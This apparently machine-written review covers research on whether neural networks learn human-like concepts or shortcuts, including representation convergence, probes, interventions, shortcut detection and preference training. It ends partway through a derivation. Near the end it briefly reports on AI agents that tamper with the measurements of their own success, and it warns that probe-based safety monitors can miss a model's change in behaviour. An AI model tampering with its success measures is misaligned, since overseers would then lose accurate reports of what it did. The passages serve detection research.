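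In 2024, Huh and colleagues applied this measure to 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, comparing each item's ten nearest neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with image models. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever kind of data they learned from.

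Absolute agreement was low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one pair of models on these pictures, far above the 0.01 expected by chance. At that score, the two models shared between one and two of every ten neighbours.

The hypothesis is about agreement between models, so it supports human-like concepts only if people share the same structure. In *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues compared 630 models with brain scans of four people looking at natural scenes. Models that performed better matched the scans more closely. The correlation between performance and similarity to the scans was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. These correlations fell to 0.54 and 0.31 after controlling for model size, so size explained only part of the relationship.

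### From Plato to Aristotle

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size can also distort similarity measures. Some of the evidence for convergence came from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. The usual versions of CKA give unrelated models a score above zero, and this score rises with the number of activations per layer relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so larger models have more chances of a high score by luck.

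Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that each picture got the wrong caption, and repeating the whole calculation many times. This gives a threshold τ that mismatched data exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

If two small models have a similarity score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and two large models have a score of 0.45 with a threshold of 0.37, the calibrated scores are 0.125 and 0.127. Almost all of the apparent growth in similarity is therefore an effect of model size.

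They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. This is a weaker claim than convergence on the overall geometry, since two models with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours.

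Even these neighbourhoods may be coarse. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million pictures instead of 1,024, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car as a car's neighbour. In a large one, the image model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 pictures, but 1% of 15 million is 150,000. When the researchers kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection, agreement was stable. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently.

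Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies reach different conclusions largely because their measures require different degrees of agreement. They also question the calibration result. For one family of language models, calibrating the best match over all layers turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When they compared a fixed middle or final layer instead, the trend kept its direction after calibration. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges, but all sides accept that models agree about broad categories.

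### Shared data and different reasoning

Similar activations do not guarantee similar reasoning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 16 language models 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness. They split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. The average similarity between models' activations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 in the layers before this point and 0.274 in the layers after it.

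The models were more alike on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830), although maths showed the opposite pattern. A probe trained on one model could predict whether another would answer correctly slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome. But removing the information this kind of probe used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode problems similarly but reason about them differently.

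Networks with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models in the same check, so high similarity doesn't require learned concepts. The low similarity in later layers could reflect different reasoning, but it could also arise because these layers prepare the next piece of text and the models divide text into pieces differently.

When models learn similar representations, the cause may be their data. Most photographs show things that people found worth photographing, and captions describe what people noticed in them. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that independently trained models share a good deal of structure. They cite a study by Schnaus and colleagues that matched pictures to category names using only the relations within each set, without any examples of correct matches. The method got 51.1%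 right on ten categories, compared with 10% by guessing.

But Ramidi and Scharp reject the inference that this structure is a fundamental level of reality. It could come from the algorithms that produce the representations, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where people generated all the data. This makes it hard to test natural abstraction on models that learned from similar human data. If the shared structure comes from people, that would explain why models have human-like concepts, but it would give little reason to expect them in a system that learned mainly from other sources.

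### Right answers from unintended rules

Another disadvantage of testing models on familiar objects and words is that a model may have learned how people talk about them. Abstract puzzles instead require a solver to apply a concept in a new setting. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) has simpler puzzles of this kind, organised around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

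Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models to state the rule behind each puzzle as well as produce the grid. They classified each rule as intended, unintended (it fits the examples but misses the concept) or wrong. In one puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 stated the intended rule, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. The models received the grids as tables of numbers arbitrarily assigned to colours, so the text format created a spurious feature that does not exist in the picture.

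| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% |
| People | 73% | About 7% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but the rules show that it relied on the intended concepts less often. People tended to describe objects and shapes, while the models more often referred to cells, rows and values.

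The comparison somewhat favours people, who saw pictures instead of tables of numbers and might have used similar shortcuts if given the tables. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the human rules for correct grids. A model may not have used the rule it stated, but the grid was consistent with the rule in more than 90% of the cases they checked. A single rule is still weak evidence of how a model usually solves a puzzle, because when the models attempted a sample of the puzzles three times, the rule's classification stayed the same in only a little over half the cases.

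Accuracy can also underestimate a model. When the puzzles were pictures, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. In many cases, it had apparently found the right concept but failed to draw the result correctly.

These results do not show that such puzzles are hard for AI now. All three models date from 2025, and an early version of o3 had already scored 88% on a set of the original ARC puzzles, while people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles and tested open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best one, with 27 billion weights, got 63% of the grids right. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

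Each puzzle has ten test grids, which makes shortcuts easier to detect because an accidental rule is likely to fail on at least one. Every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model with an independent 63% chance of solving each grid would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles, so the successes were concentrated in certain puzzles. The models may have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and only a partial one for others.

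Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' activations and found that puzzles clustered more by the action the solver had to perform on the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, than by concepts such as "inside and outside". This grouping differs from the benchmark's, but moving something is a human concept too, and nobody has established that people would group the same puzzles by the designers' 16 concepts.

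*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2022) describes a test that does not depend on stated rules. One set of tasks was created from abstract rules, and another had matching statistics but did not follow the rules. People did better on the first set, while neural networks did about equally well on both and slightly better on the second. This suggests that people used the rules and the networks used statistical patterns that accompany them. The networks were trained for these tasks, so the result may not apply to today's language models.

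### Monkeys, children and networks

*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compares more than 200 networks with macaques, American children and adults, and the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia. It uses three match-to-sample tasks, in which the participant sees one item and chooses which of several others goes with it. The tasks involve similarity in appearance and meaning, the regularity of shapes, and relations between items.

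As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' and the monkeys' choices both differed more from those of human adults. A network that fails to choose as an adult does may therefore still resemble another animal, though its failures could have a different cause from a monkey's.

The networks' internal similarities partly matched those of all the human groups, which the researchers interpret as a sign of partly shared strategies. The match doesn't establish this, because models with similar activations can use them differently. How closely a network matched people also depended on its architecture, size and training, including whether it had learned from language, so the difference from adults is not a fixed property of neural networks.

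### Where people expect a model to succeed

People who use a model rarely know which concepts it has learned. They see it get some things right and others wrong, and guess from this what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern of guesses the human generalisation function. They collected 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 tasks and found them consistent enough for a program to predict.

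If a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from what people expect, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 10. A strong model impresses its users, so they give it 100 questions. It gets 90 right and scores 90 − 100 = −10 points. A weaker model has made obvious mistakes, so its users trust it with only 20 simple questions. It gets 19 right and scores 19 − 10 = 9 points.

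Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse in this way when mistakes have serious consequences. GPT-4 is an old model, and users' expectations have probably changed since 2024. But the problem can occur even if a model has human-like concepts and hasn't learned a shortcut. A person who can solve a difficult equation can nearly always add two small numbers, so people expect the same of a model, which may get the sum wrong.

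## Looking inside models for the features they use

Some researchers look for a model's concepts in its activations instead of its behaviour. A probe can detect a feature that the model does not use, so they also remove or change the feature inside the model and check whether the output changes.

### A feature that a probe can read but the model ignores

A tiny classifier that tells cows from camels could have two units. Its inputs are a, which is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and g, which is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. Unit 1 computes a + g, unit 2 computes a − g, and the output is their sum, where a positive number means "cow". The sum is 2a, so the ground has no effect on the output.

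| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Output with the ground removed | Output with unit 2 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cow on sand | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Camel on grass | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Camel on sand | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A probe that subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 gets 2g, so it identifies the ground in every picture. Replacing both units' values with their average makes the difference always 0, and no probe can then recover the ground, but the output stays the same.

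But a careless intervention can mislead researchers. If they set unit 2 to 0, the model no longer favours either answer for a cow on sand, wrongly suggesting that it needed the grass. A badly chosen set of pictures can also mislead them. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, unit 1 alone predicts the ground, so a probe for the ground may learn to read unit 1. Removing unit 1 then destroys the model's answers, and a researcher might conclude that the model relies on grass.

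Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, asked language models how many days lie between two dates. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, a probe recovered the dates, explaining up to 99.6% of the variation. But removing the directions the probe used lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, about as much as removing random directions. The researchers then searched the same layer for directions that the answers did depend on. Removing four of these reduced accuracy from 42% to 0%.

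They also measured the angle between the probe's directions and the ones that mattered. In a space with d dimensions, two random sets of k directions typically lie at an angle of about

arccos √(k/d)

With k = 2 and d = 2,304, the expected angle for random directions is 88.3°. The measured angle was 88°, so the probe's directions were no closer to the important ones than expected by chance.

A search for directions whose removal hurts performance will tend to find some, so the drop to 0% needs a comparison. Removing four random directions had almost no effect, and removing the four directions found by the search hurt performance far less on questions unrelated to dates. Probes also recovered dates well from an untrained network, presumably because the dates are in the input. Fadnavis and colleagues warn that a probe used as a safety monitor could keep detecting a feature after the model has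 stopped using it.

The reverse mismatch also occurs. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) identified a direction that very strongly affected the behaviour of a model that handles pictures and text. Using this direction to distinguish two kinds of task worked only 54% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions, so a search for the most readable direction would have missed it.

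### When interventions mislead

Interventions are better evidence than probes that a model uses a feature, but they can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that common interventions push activations outside their normal range. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others activate pathways that would otherwise stay inactive, so the model's response is poor evidence of how it works on ordinary inputs.

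Components can also stand in for one another. Suppose two units each detect cows, and the model answers "cow" if at least one is active. When both are active, switching off only one doesn't change the answer, even though the answer depends on the pair. Activation patching, a standard method, replaces one component's activation with its value from a different input. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the measured effect includes both the component's own contribution and its interactions with other components.

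The layer at which researchers intervene also matters. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, gave image classifiers two versions of a picture, with and without a misleading cue such as the background behind a bird. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the version without the cue. In early layers, this undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction. In 86% to 93% of cases, it stopped doing so after a certain layer, typically about 60% of the way through the network, because information about the cue had by then spread to other locations. A researcher who intervened only in a late layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the model did not use the cue.

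### Tracing a shortcut through a vision model

These methods are most useful when a model fails in a new setting and nobody knows which shortcut caused the failure. Gröbner, Arnold and Clement address this case in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, a workshop paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They start with a model trained on biased data and automatically pick out recurring visual patterns in its activations. A pattern is a candidate shortcut if it predicts the label in the biased data but not after the data change. Example image regions define each pattern, so nobody has to name it in advance.

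The researchers then looked for the same patterns in a second model, trained without the bias, and found them there too, clearly separable and in coherent parts of the image. When they restored the biased data, the patterns in this model predicted the label again. A model that never learned the shortcut can therefore represent it nearly as well as one that did.

To test whether the model used the patterns, the researchers intervened on the image regions that contained them. Weakening the patterns changed how much the biased model's predictions relied on them. The researchers could trace most patterns through the network until the last stage, where the model merges information from all locations before it classifies the image. The study used one benchmark built to contain spurious correlations, so it is unclear how well the method finds shortcuts in models trained on ordinary data.

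### Explanations that miss unknown shortcuts

Developers have long used simpler tools to look for shortcuts. The most popular are attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an answer. In an early success, one map showed that a classifier was identifying wolves by the snow behind them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether post hoc explanations can reveal a spurious signal when nobody knows what to look for. They trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave the pictures in one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a spurious signal. To check that each affected model used the signal, they added it to new pictures and counted the model as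 relying on it if more than 85% of its answers switched to the associated class.

Attribution maps highlighted the tag when it was present, but they often highlighted it in normal models too. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal one that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical and two unrelated pictures score close to 0. For the hand X-rays, maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, and maps from normal models scored 0.46 to 0.61. A developer who saw only maps from a normal model could easily have suspected a shortcut that did not exist. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

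Another tool measures how strongly a model's answers respond to concepts that the user lists. It gave fewer false alarms, but if the tag was not listed, the scores for the other concepts showed no sign of a problem.

The researchers also showed explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and asked whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The table gives the median rating, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), for classifiers that relied on a spurious signal.

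| Explanation shown | Not warned about spurious signals | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of listed concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had been warned and also saw the concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a measure that works for every type of explanation, and argued that some types may detect unknown spurious signals after all.

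*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) presents a method for detecting shortcuts that people may be unable to see. The method ranks image regions by their importance to each of three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as a patient's sex. If the tested model ranks regions much as the attribute predictor does, it may be using the same regions to infer the attribute. Users have to choose the attribute, but they don't need to recognise the visual cue.

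*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses false alarms caused by correlations in the test data. The method estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the correct answer. In the two-unit cow classifier, the ground explains half the variation in the units but none in the output. Tracking a concept's share from layer to layer can therefore show whether the model discards that concept.

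The researchers tested this on skin-cancer classifiers by adding the outline of a microscope lens to some pictures of melanoma. One classifier was trained on pictures without the outline, so that classifier could not have learned to rely on it. As the outline became more common in the melanoma test pictures, a probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to it, while ICON attributed less than 1% to it in the last two layers. For classifiers trained on pictures with the outline, the importance ICON attributed to it for the output rose from about 0% to 43% as the outline became more common in training.

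ICON also reports how much of the variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large remainder could mean that the model uses something not on the list, or that it stores a listed concept in a way this linear method cannot detect. In a similar validation test, *Hide and Seek* (2026) reports that the importance it gave to real concepts fell as models came to rely on a planted shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image collections. All these tests depend on shortcuts that researchers planted, because otherwise the researchers would not know the right answer.

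### Adding on a clock

Researchers sometimes try to work out a network's entire method instead of checking for one feature at a time. Nanda, Chan and colleagues did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) for small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks turned each number into a rotation and added them by combining the rotations.

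On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°. To add 9 and 5, combine 270° and 150° to get 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. With p numbers on the clock, the network in effect gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where k is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The score is 1 for the correct answer. With k = 1 and p = 12, the answers on either side score 0.87, so a little noise could cause a mistake. Adding the scores for k = 1 and k = 5 gives the correct answer 2 points and the next best only 1. The trained networks likewise combined several values of k.

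Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the calculation. They also used it to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to get new ones right. The rotation method grew gradually while the network still relied mostly on memorised answers, and the network later removed the memorised part, although the change looks sudden from the outside.

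People can understand the clock method, and it works on every input, but they don't usually add that way. Such networks also learn other methods. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), different training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

### Adding with many rules of thumb

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and their methods are less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. In the middle and later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, did most of the computation. Each unit responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raised the score of answers that fitted it. One unit, for example, favoured results between 150 and 180.

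Many weak rules can together identify one answer. Suppose one unit favours results from 150 to 180, another favours 140 to 160, and a third favours results ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, fits all three.

To check this account, the researchers switched off all the units that followed one type of rule. Accuracy, which started at 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied and by less on other problems. They also used a problem's numbers to predict which units the model would need to solve it, and switching off those units did much more damage than switching off the same number of other units. The model made mistakes because the rules that applied gave the correct answer too little support, not because too few rules applied.

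Anthropic researchers described a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the model added 36 and 59, some features approximated the sum while others computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

People use similar rules when they estimate sums and check last digits. But a pupil who learns to carry can add numbers of any length, while a collection of partial rules may fail on numbers it covers badly. These results concern answers produced in one step. A model that writes out its working can use the school method, so the results give little evidence of how well current models do arithmetic when they can reason before answering.

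### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Language models may have human-like concepts because they learned from human text. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could detect many human chess concepts in its network. A method for finding recurring patterns without labels also found several that people could interpret.

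This is better evidence for natural abstractions than agreement between models trained on similar human data. Human players and AlphaZero had little in common except the game, so the game probably makes these concepts useful. However, probes cannot show that AlphaZero used the concepts to choose its moves. A board game with fixed rules is also much simpler than most of the world.

AlphaZero also had concepts that strong human players lacked. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts,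 studied AlphaZero's moves and solved new puzzles. The grandmasters did better on the new puzzles, though they did not pick up every concept.

The features in adversarial images are so faint that people may never learn to use them, but these chess concepts were only unfamiliar. People can sometimes learn a concept that nobody has yet. The study cannot show how often, because the researchers selected teachable concepts, and four of the world's best players are not typical learners. Some of the players' improvement could also have come from practice with the puzzles.

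Results from another chess network seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Probes identified human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% in deep ones. Accuracy also fell on Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. They conclude that the network's representations become less like human concepts in deeper layers.

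That conclusion does not necessarily follow from the evidence. A network may use a concept early and then discard it once it has affected the choice of move. The drop on Chess960 could partly be a failure of the probes, which were trained on ordinary positions. Interventions on the early layers would help show whether the concepts influence play.

### Equal outputs from disordered networks

A network may be badly organised internally even if it gives the right output on every test. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Kumar and colleagues, proposes that ordinary training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network stores one piece of knowledge as several disconnected fragments, and entangled if functions that should be independent interfere with each other.

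Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some had evolved on a website where visitors repeatedly chose the pictures they found interesting, and others were conventionally trained to reproduce the same pictures. Both kinds drew the same pictures, but changing one weight in an evolved network often altered a meaningful part of the picture, such as the skull's mouth. Similar changes to the conventionally trained networks tended to distort the picture in ways that made little sense.

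If large models are organised like this, tests of their outputs could overestimate how well their knowledge will transfer to new situations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two networks can be equivalent on all observed data but respond differently to interventions. However, a large model's tasks are much more varied than drawing one picture, and that variety might reward better organisation. The evolved networks also differed in both training method and history, since people had steered them through many earlier pictures.

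Apparent disorder can also come from the way researchers describe a network. Earlier studies of networks that perform modular multiplication found a dense, confusing mixture of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that this mixture was an artefact of analysing the networks with mathematics suited to addition. With mathematics suited to multiplication, the same networks looked simple, because they were turning multiplication into addition on a clock.

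The trick is to multiply numbers by adding exponents, as with logarithms. If we keep only the remainder after dividing by 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. So 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, and adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives 12, which also leaves a remainder of 5. A researcher who did not think of exponents could easily have called this network's method alien.

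### Finding only what has a name

The main objection to the evidence from inside models is that researchers look for features they can name. If a network contained both human-like and alien features, probes for human concepts would find only the human-like ones, and a researcher who looked through the other units would be more likely to report those that made sense. Their findings would then show that human-like features exist, but not that they are typical.

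Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their work. They classified 91% of the important units as following some rule, but they devised the rule types after looking at the units. A unit counted as a match if it overlapped by more than 60% with the pattern expected from a rule, so the label could miss much of what the unit did. They could not clearly identify a pattern in the unclassified units.

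Researchers can also fail to notice that a human category fits a model badly. Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) searched a language model for units specialised in the relation between products and the companies that make them, and found no strong set. They got much better results with the narrower relation between cars and their makers. A researcher who tested only the broad category might have concluded that the model had no localised knowledge of this kind.

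One reply is that researchers can test a label by intervening on the model. If a unit's label correctly predicts which answers will change when they switch the unit off, the label describes something real about the model, however they chose it. This answers the objection that the labels are imaginary, but researchers may still have missed other features.

Finding patterns first and having people interpret them later reduces the bias in the search. The study of shortcut concepts in vision models and the work on AlphaZero both used this approach. The bias can return when people decide which patterns to report. For example, Schut and colleagues deliberately kept only concepts that could be taught.

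Researchers can also measure how much their labelled features leave out, as ICON does for a layer's activations, but such figures can be misread. Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, which measures whether they found the right components, not whether they described them correctly. A stricter test would replace each component with the rule its label describes and check how much of the model's performance remains. Any loss would set a limit on how much of the model's method the human descriptions had captured.

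## Training methods that change which feature wins

Switching off part of a trained network can show which features its answers depend on, but not why training favoured them. To find out why, researchers change the training and check whether the network shifts from the spurious feature to the intended concept. If it does, the outcome depended at least partly on what they changed. Naming the feature in the prompt and adding more varied examples each produced this shift in some language models. Showing a classifier each picture at several resolutions did not remove the features that people can't interpret.

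### Birds on the wrong background

Shiori Sagawa and colleagues created the standard test case, Waterbirds, in 2019 by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. In training, 95% of the birds appear on their expected background. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 184 show a land bird on water and 56 show a water bird on land. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where its accuracy is lowest.

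*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary training with two ways of using a language model to guide an image network. One trains the network to treat pictures as similar when the written descriptions of their classes are similar. The other inserts a fixed block from a language model between the image network and its final classifier.

| | Land bird on land | Water bird on water | Land bird on water | Water bird on land |
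|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.3% | 77.0% | 40.8% | 12.5% |
| Guided by class descriptions | 96.9% | 83.5% | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| With a language-model block | 96.7% | 86.8% | 46.1% | 20.2% |

Both kinds of guidance helped, but even with the better one, the network misclassified four out of five water birds on land. Information about what the classes mean helped little when the network could still use the background to classify the training pictures.

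Reweighting the training pictures changes which features give a low training error. A rule that classifies birds by background alone gets 240 of the 4,795 training pictures wrong, or 5%. If the four combinations of bird type and background are given equal total weight, so that a water bird on land counts about 62 times as much as a land bird on land, the same rule's weighted error is 50%. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed, adjusts the weights during training to give more weight to whichever combination currently has the highest error.

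Both methods require someone to label the backgrounds as well as the birds. Large networks can also memorise the 56 rare pictures, as Shah and colleagues' networks memorised exceptions to a 95% rule. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO helped large networks only when training also limited memorisation, for example with a strong penalty on large weights.

In 2022, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found a remedy that needs less training. They took an ordinarily trained network and retrained only its last layer, on a small set of pictures in which birds and backgrounds were balanced. This worked about as well as more elaborate methods. As with ViT and shapes, the network had already learned usable features of the birds but gave them too little weight. These remedies are now standard. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) lists them as background to a newer version of the problem, in which language-model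 agents learn to call a tool because of an irrelevant cue.

### When no training picture breaks the pattern

If every bird in training matches its background, as in the cow and camel grid, there are no exceptions to count more heavily. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, therefore train two classifiers to find both rules and leave the choice between them until later. Their method, ACE, also needs unlabelled pictures from the new setting, where birds and backgrounds sometimes don't match. It works as follows:

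1. Train both classifiers to give the right answers on the labelled pictures.
2. For each unlabelled picture, calculate the probability that classifier 1 answers "water bird" and classifier 2 "land bird", and the probability of the reverse.
3. Select the pictures with the highest probability of each kind of disagreement.
4. Train the classifiers to disagree more confidently on the selected pictures, while still getting the labelled ones right.
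5. Repeat, gradually selecting a larger share of the pictures up to a set limit.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The last two columns come from multiplying the two classifiers' probabilities.

| Unlabelled picture | Classifier 1: chance of "water bird" | Classifier 2: chance of "water bird" | Chance of 1 "water", 2 "land" | Chance of 1 "land", 2 "water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
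| Land bird on land | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Water bird on land | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Land bird on water | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The classifiers barely differ at first, but they differ most on the two mismatched pictures, so ACE selects those. Training then pushes classifier 1 towards following the bird and classifier 2 towards following the background. It doesn't push them apart on the matched pictures, where both rules give the same answer.

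The limit in the last step is the smallest share of new pictures on which the user expects the two rules to disagree. Two earlier methods make stronger assumptions. DivDis works best when the two concepts are uncorrelated in the new pictures, and D-BAT works best when they always disagree. On six image and text datasets with a perfect correlation in training, ACE with a limit of 10% beat the other methods when the rules disagreed on 10% of the new inputs. With a limit of 50%, it did best when they disagreed on at least half, but poorly when they disagreed on fewer. The user therefore needs a reasonable estimate of this share, which nobody has measured, although the classifiers' error on held-out data gives some indication.

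Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on the original version of Waterbirds, where the correlation is not perfect.

| | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, limit of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The clearest result, in the middle column, is that one of ACE's classifiers learned to recognise backgrounds, although the training labels named only birds. ACE's lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is too small to be good evidence that ACE performs better, given how widely the results varied between runs.

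The researchers used the correct test labels to decide which classifier counted as the one for birds. In practice, somebody would have to label a few new pictures to make that choice. The classifiers can also learn to disagree about something unrelated to either concept, so the intended rule may not be among the candidates. (Two of the researchers work for Aligned AI, a company that partly funded the study, and a patent on the method is pending.)

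They also applied ACE to AI agents that tamper with the measurements of their own success. In trusted training data, the measurements always match what happened, so "the outcome was good" and "the measurements look good" are perfectly correlated. ACE separated the two fairly well without using measurements from the untrusted data. A probe that looked for evidence of tampering did better on both tasks, but it used those measurements.

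### Flawless preferences, spurious weights

Developers also train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, as Tien and colleagues did with simulated robots. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) argues that such training generally gives weight to spurious features even if every label is right, and that more data of the same kind doesn't help.

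Suppose a model uses only two features of a response, its true value and its length, and people always choose the more valuable response in a pair. In half the pairs, the better response is ahead by 3 units of value, and in the other half by 1. In both halves, it is 1 unit longer in three quarters of the pairs and 1 unit shorter in the rest. On average, the better response is 2 units more valuable and 0.5 units longer. The first training step changes the weights in proportion to these averages, so length gains weight immediately.

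Later steps could in principle remove it. Moya and colleagues derive an approximate condition for where the weights settle:

Σ × weights = (2/β) × average difference between winner and loser

Here Σ is a table of the average products of the differences, and β is a setting that controls how far the model can move from its starting point. In the example, the average squared difference is (9 + 1)/2 = 5 for value and 1 for length, and the average product of the two differences is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With β = 2, the weights v (for value) and l (for length) satisfy

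5v + l = 2

v + l = 0.5

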